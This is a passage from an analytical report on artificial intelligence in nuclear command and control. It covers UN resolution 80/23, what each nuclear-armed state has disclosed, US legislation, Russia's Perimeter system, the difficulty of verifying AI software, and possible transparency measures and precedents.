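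The states that want a stricter standard could pursue one at the first review conference of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was due in November. All six original sponsors of resolution 80/23 belong to the treaty, and at the conference they could agree on a detailed definition of human control over nuclear command without Russian or American objections. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so none would have to follow the definition or comment on it.

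### A research centre with five unusual donors

Researchers may find the subject easier to discuss than diplomats do. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body in Geneva, has a new centre on AI, and its head says that all five nuclear-weapon States fund it. Those States include the United States, which told the First Committee in 2025 that it rejected every attempt by the UN to assert control over AI. Funding the centre would be consistent with that position, because a research centre has no control over AI.

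India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not among the five. A government can fund a research centre without promising anything about nuclear command. It may want studies of drones or software testing, and it may hope that being a donor will keep the researchers away from awkward subjects. It would also help to know how much each government gives and whether it attaches conditions, since a small contribution towards a conference is a much weaker sign of interest than several years of unrestricted money.

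Still, the five have agreed on very little else about military AI. Earlier UN discussions stalled on questions better suited to technical staff than to ambassadors, such as which steps in a warning system count as critical and what an officer needs to see before trusting an alert. Researchers could propose answers using hypothetical warning systems, so that no government would have to reveal its own. Russia gave the lack of such definitions as a reason for voting no, and it would be helping to pay for this work.

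## What the states have disclosed and what others could check

Governments publish very little about AI in their nuclear forces, so researchers who design hypothetical warning systems have to guess how closely their designs resemble real ones. In resolution 80/23 the General Assembly asked the nuclear-weapon States to publish doctrines on the subject. As far as outsiders know, none had done so a year later. The closest equivalents are single sentences in the reports that Russia and the United States each submitted to the 2026 NPT review conference. Neither government explained how it carries out its promise. France had already filed a report in 2025, according to Strategic Simplicity, so its restatement of the 2022 formula may be older than the resolution. China's white paper came out the month before the vote on the resolution.

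| State | Published doctrine, law or promise | Accounts of actual or planned AI use | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Law of 2024 on AI and nuclear safeguards; human "in the loop" (2026) | Commanders call AI integral to Strategic Command's mission | Whether AI assesses warnings or ranks strike options |
| Russia | Only the president decides; "decisive" human involvement (2026) | Russian sources describe AI in military decision support | Whether the Perimeter launch system has changed since Soviet times |
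| China | Human control over the decision (2024); "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | Interest in AI for early warning and command | What is in service |
| France | Three-state formula | None known for nuclear command | Which actions it considers critical |
| United Kingdom | Human political control "at all times" (2022) | Research on risks; no projects named | Which actions it considers critical |
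| India | Statements that humans decide | No sign of concrete plans | How it would check AI-assisted warnings |
| Pakistan | Statement that only humans should decide | None known | Nearly everything |
| Israel | None; arsenal undeclared | None known for nuclear command | Everything |
| North Korea | Law of 2022 on "automatic" retaliation | None known for nuclear command | Whether a machine or an officer would launch |

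### American law and practice

The United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have a law on AI and nuclear use, which took effect in December 2024 as part of the annual defence act. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

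The section is weaker than it sounds because it is a statement of policy, with no penalty and nobody assigned to check compliance. It also protects the human actions that carry out a president's decision, not those that inform it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

Congress may pass a stricter law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It did add general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that require operators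 to be able to intervene and systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. If these rules also apply to nuclear planning software, the records could be more useful than the ban, because investigators could find out why a program had recommended a target.

As of 17 November, the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common version of the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Senate failed to open debate on its text on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The reported obstacles were the size of the budget and military action against Iran, not the nuclear clause.

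American commanders have been fairly open about wanting AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics provide "decision advantage". The current commander, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret vast streams of data. It is hard to tell from these statements which steps of nuclear command and control use AI, because Correll's description would fit either a tool that sorts satellite pictures or a program that ranks strike options.

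The Pentagon does not plan a new nuclear posture review, which could have settled the question. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 review was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The promise to keep a human in the loop came from the 2022 review, so it now depends on the administration's later statements. At the NPT conference, the United States nonetheless cited its 2026 defence and security strategies as proof of its transparency.

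The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was also revising its nuclear employment guidance to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Adding options for limited strikes would give planning software more to do. Such guidance is normally secret, so outsiders may never learn whether it includes a rule on AI.

### What is known about the other states

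Much of the evidence on China and Russia comes from what their officials and military writers discuss. The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found Chinese interest in AI for early warning, command decisions and missile guidance. Russian sources described AI as already in use for decision support in daily activities and combat management, and some thought it could help plan retaliation. None of this proves that either country has put AI into its nuclear command system. Chinese experts have warned against trusting AI too much.

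The foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders tightly control the weapons and the country's military AI is at an early stage. The foundation also wants India to upgrade its command systems to keep pace with its neighbours. India's restraint may therefore last only until it is able to automate further.

North Korea's published 2022 law on nuclear forces, adopted that September, does not mention AI, but it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers have standing orders to fire if Kim Jong Un is killed. Standing orders seem more likely because they need far less technology, but nobody outside the country can be sure.

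Israel can hardly publish a doctrine for weapons it does not admit to having.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Russia inherited a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put on duty in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leaders in Moscow. Most reliable information about it comes from people who worked on Soviet command systems, especially the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich and others for his book *The Dead Hand*.

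By their account, Perimeter worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system and so gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, light and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links were dead and explosions had occurred, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
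5. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without a crew but rejected it, so the popular picture of a computer that would end the world by itself is probably wrong. But the crew would have been in a worse position than Petrov, because they would have been underground with no colleague elsewhere to telephone and little information besides the machine's readings. Perimeter, which ran on fixed rules rather than AI, meets the narrowest standard of human control but probably fails any standard that covers the information behind a decision.

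Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. That is a good argument if the sensors work and the leaders trust them.

General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known whether the crew is still there, what now activates the system, or whether Russia has added AI to it. Russia would be keeping its promise of "decisive human involvement" if the crew remained. If Russia had removed the crew, foreign governments would have no obvious way of finding out. They were able to track test flights of the command rockets in the early 1980s, yet the Western public learned of the system only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

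### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Other countries can count missile launchers by satellite. Kimball estimates that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers, China about 550 (including empty silos), and France and Britain about 96 between them. He argues that the five states could freeze these numbers and verify much of the freeze with their own satellites. A state that secretly built a new silo would have to hide months of construction.

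An AI model is a file, so a government can copy it onto another computer without any change that a satellite could detect. The building that houses the computer looks the same from outside whether the software recommends a launch or schedules repairs.

Inspectors inside the building would do only slightly better. They could calculate a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it on their next visit to check that the program is the same without reading it. But the fingerprint would not show what the program does or prove that the computer on display is the one officers would use in a war. Legitimate security updates would also change the fingerprint, so the inspectors would keep finding differences and have to take the host's word that they were harmless.

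Reading the program would not be enough to check a state's claims either. In a conventional program, an inspector can look for the line that triggers an alarm. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, and even its developers can't work out from them how it will respond to every input. The same model's output can also inform an officer's decision or trigger an action automatically, depending on what it is connected to, so an inspector would also need to see the connections and the officers' procedures.

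Software is even harder to check because it can be changed so quickly. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases. These visits were useful because nobody can build a hundred missiles between inspections. But an officer could replace a program, or switch off the requirement for human approval, minutes after the inspectors left.

The host also has a strong reason not to let them in, because opening its system to reassure a rival might make the system less safe. If an adversary learns that a warning program ignores objects below a certain brightness, it can try to design a missile that stays below it. With a copy of the model, the adversary could try thousands of false signals in private until one worked. RSIS argues that checking the integrity of AI is critical to confidence in these systems, but that states design them to be isolated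 and opaque.

Physical separation is probably the easiest safeguard to check. Kimball wants warning algorithms to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and an inspector can at least see whether a cable connects two machines. It is much harder to prove that there is no other cable somewhere in a bunker. Even with complete separation, a person who believes a false warning could still pass it on.

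### What each measure would reveal

A published doctrine is the easiest disclosure for a government to make, because the government chooses the words. It shows what the government wants others to believe, and outsiders would learn of a breach only if an official, a leaked document or a purchase contradicted it. Doctrines still help legislators and journalists, who can quote them when they ask questions. BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) warns that states without a shared idea of transparency may talk past one another. For example, a government may think it has been open because it published a strategy, while its rival wanted to know who checks an alarm.

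A description of who must approve what would be more useful. Outsiders would learn where people are supposed to intervene, for instance before an attack warning goes to the president. They couldn't watch the approvals being given, but a retired officer or an inquiry into a false alarm could show that a required one never was. An attacker could also learn whom to deceive or kill. Naming posts without their locations would reduce this risk, though China and Pakistan would still have more to lose than the United States because their forces are smaller.

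States could also agree on a list of functions closed to AI. Kimball's proposals would include launch authority, the selection of nuclear targets and wartime retargeting. If anyone discovered a breach, it would be clear that it was one, which is a big improvement on a promise about "critical" actions. The list would reveal little about existing systems, although a state's refusal to close a function would suggest it wanted AI there. States would permanently give up a military option, and the Senate committee's willingness to close the launch decision but not targeting suggests how far American politicians will currently go. The list should cover all automation, not just AI.

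Rivals would learn the most about whether human checks work by exchanging information on tests and failures. If a state reported that its software had produced 50 false alarms in exercises and officers had caught 49, others could judge its promise of human control by the results. If a state claimed that people check every alert but could not give an example of someone overruling the machine, others would have reason to doubt the claim. Such figures are sensitive and easy to falsify, so this is one of the most demanding measures.

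The United States and Russia have cooperated on faulty software before. In December 1999, they feared that computers would misread the date in the year 2000 and produce false missile warnings, so Russian officers came to an air force base in Colorado and watched American warning data with their hosts over the new year. Neither country had to show the other its code. But both governments knew when the danger would come and that it would soon pass, whereas an AI model can fail on any day.

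The Pentagon may soon collect the kind of data an exchange would need. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. Both are reportedly for use inside the American government.

Incident notification, perhaps through the new US–China channel, would require much less disclosure, because a state would reveal only that something had gone wrong. Doing so would cause the state some embarrassment and perhaps leave it briefly vulnerable. A state that stayed silent after a visible accident would clearly have broken its promise. But notification would not expose a state that had secretly removed people from its command system, as long as nothing failed.

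The five nuclear-weapon States could also compare their promises in the consultations that the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) describes. They published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, and adding "human control" to it would show whether Russia and the United States mean the same thing by that term. This would make a breach easier to define, though it would not expose one.

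The five nuclear-weapon states have made almost no use of the talks for this, though the talks require little effort. Liang and Flatoff's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, written before the 2026 review conference, found no signs of progress in the talks. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts, which could also include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

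Most of these states would do best to start by describing the approvals they require. Such a description is specific enough for others to contradict, and a government can write one without waiting for its rivals.

### The anti-satellite precedent

Supporters of voluntary norms can point to a recent success in space. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained.

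The United States made a clear promise about its own conduct before asking others to copy it, and more than 30 countries then made the same promise. That was a better order than the one followed for AI in nuclear command. In 2025 Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, asked the nuclear-armed states to accept a standard, and none of them voted for it.

Much of the difference is that other states would see a destructive anti-satellite test but would not see an officer remove the approval step from a warning program. The test requires a missile launch and leaves a cloud of debris that radars in several countries can track for years. A state that broke its promise not to test could not plausibly deny it, and it would endanger everyone's satellites, including its own.

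The promise was also narrow. The United States gave up a type of test but kept the missiles that could destroy a satellite, and it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit one, so it lost little. The precedent is therefore limited as evidence of restraint. Still, it was sensible to choose an act that others could see, and diplomats could try the same with nuclear command.

Outsiders would have to check something other than software, such as how quickly a state can launch. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, satellites may be able to detect some of the movement needed to bring them together. Submarines at sea are a serious exception because their missiles are hidden and ready to launch. For land-based forces, the time needed to join warheads and missiles would limit the damage a bad program could do, even if no one inspected the program.

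### Can an unverifiable promise restrain a state?

A public promise of human control may constrain the government that made it, even without foreign inspectors. Officials have to write requirements for new systems, lawyers review them and engineers build them. After such a promise, a programme manager who wants a machine to launch missiles has to hide the request from some of these people or persuade them to break official policy. A law makes this even harder, because legislators control the money and can call witnesses.

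Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the promise. A president who lets a machine start a nuclear war gives up the most important power of the office. Each government would probably keep the final decision in human hands whether or not its rivals could check, so the lack of verification matters least for that decision.

The opposing case is that governments break unverifiable promises when they expect a large advantage. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years the accident was not enough to prove the breach. The United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969, stuck to that decision under the same unverifiable rule.

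A sincere promise can also change very little. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. The agreement was a friendly gesture and may have made an accidental launch slightly less dangerous, but military planners could not rely on it in a crisis.

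The supporters have the better argument about the launch decision, largely because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. Their argument is weaker for warning and planning, where AI may offer a few extra minutes or a better list of targets, and a government can adopt it gradually while a human still gives the final order. A rival that suspects this is happening may speed up its own system. According to the Observer Research Foundation, states without nuclear weapons already argue that the difficulty of verifying AI makes such mistrust worse.
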